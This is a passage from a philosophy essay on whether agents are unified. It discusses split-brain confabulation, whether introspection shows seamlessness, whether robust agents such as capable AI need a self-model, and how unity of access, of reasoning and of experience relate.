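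People may describe themselves as unified whether or not their actions have a single source, and split-brain patients provide some evidence for this. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's foot to one patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to choose related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When asked why, he said that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had not seen the snow, but it explained both choices as if one person had made them for one reason.

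The answer affects how much we can learn from introspection. Roelofs (2017) observes that human agency is seamless, in that we aren't aware of being made up of smaller, self-aware agents. If a group of agents could never be seamless, we could be sure that we aren't groups and that models of competing subagents aren't literally true. But if the brain's model of itself leaves out its parts for simplicity, we would feel seamless whether or not we were groups.

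Some writers argue that any robust agent needs a self, meaning a distinction it actively maintains between itself and its surroundings. An agent in a changing or hostile environment has to protect what keeps it working and decide which problems are worth thinking about. Its parts also need some way to reward cooperation and restrain defectors. These writers therefore expect capable AI agents to develop selves too.

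The argument does not show that an agent has to believe it is a single self. A robust agent needs to maintain itself, but it can do so without a self-model. A bacterium keeps its chemistry stable without one, and octopus arms avoid one another by a chemical signal. Long-term planning does require a self-model, because an agent that intends to give a talk in January needs to predict what it will remember and still want by then. But that model could represent the agent as many parts, just as a company plans around its departments.

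### Does one kind of unity imply another?

Unity in the rational sense requires some unity of access, because parts can't deliberate together about reasons they haven't shared. This requirement is modest, since the members of Rovane's department can exchange their thoughts slowly, by letter if necessary, and need to share only what bears on the degree.

Sharing information doesn't produce rational unity. Each of the sailors could know everything the others know and still refuse to reason with them about where to go. Similarly, an infant might have a single stream of experience before it is at all committed to acting on its best judgement.

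Rational unity doesn't seem to require unified experience either. The department can reason as one while each member has separate experiences, unless reasoning has to be conscious in a single subject. That claim would need its own argument.

The relation between access and experience is the most disputed. If experience is the same thing as global availability, a system has both kinds of unity or neither. But some philosophers think that people experience more than they can report or use. If they are right, a single subject could have experiences that it can't use in some of its decisions, and failures on split-brain tests could not show that there were two subjects.
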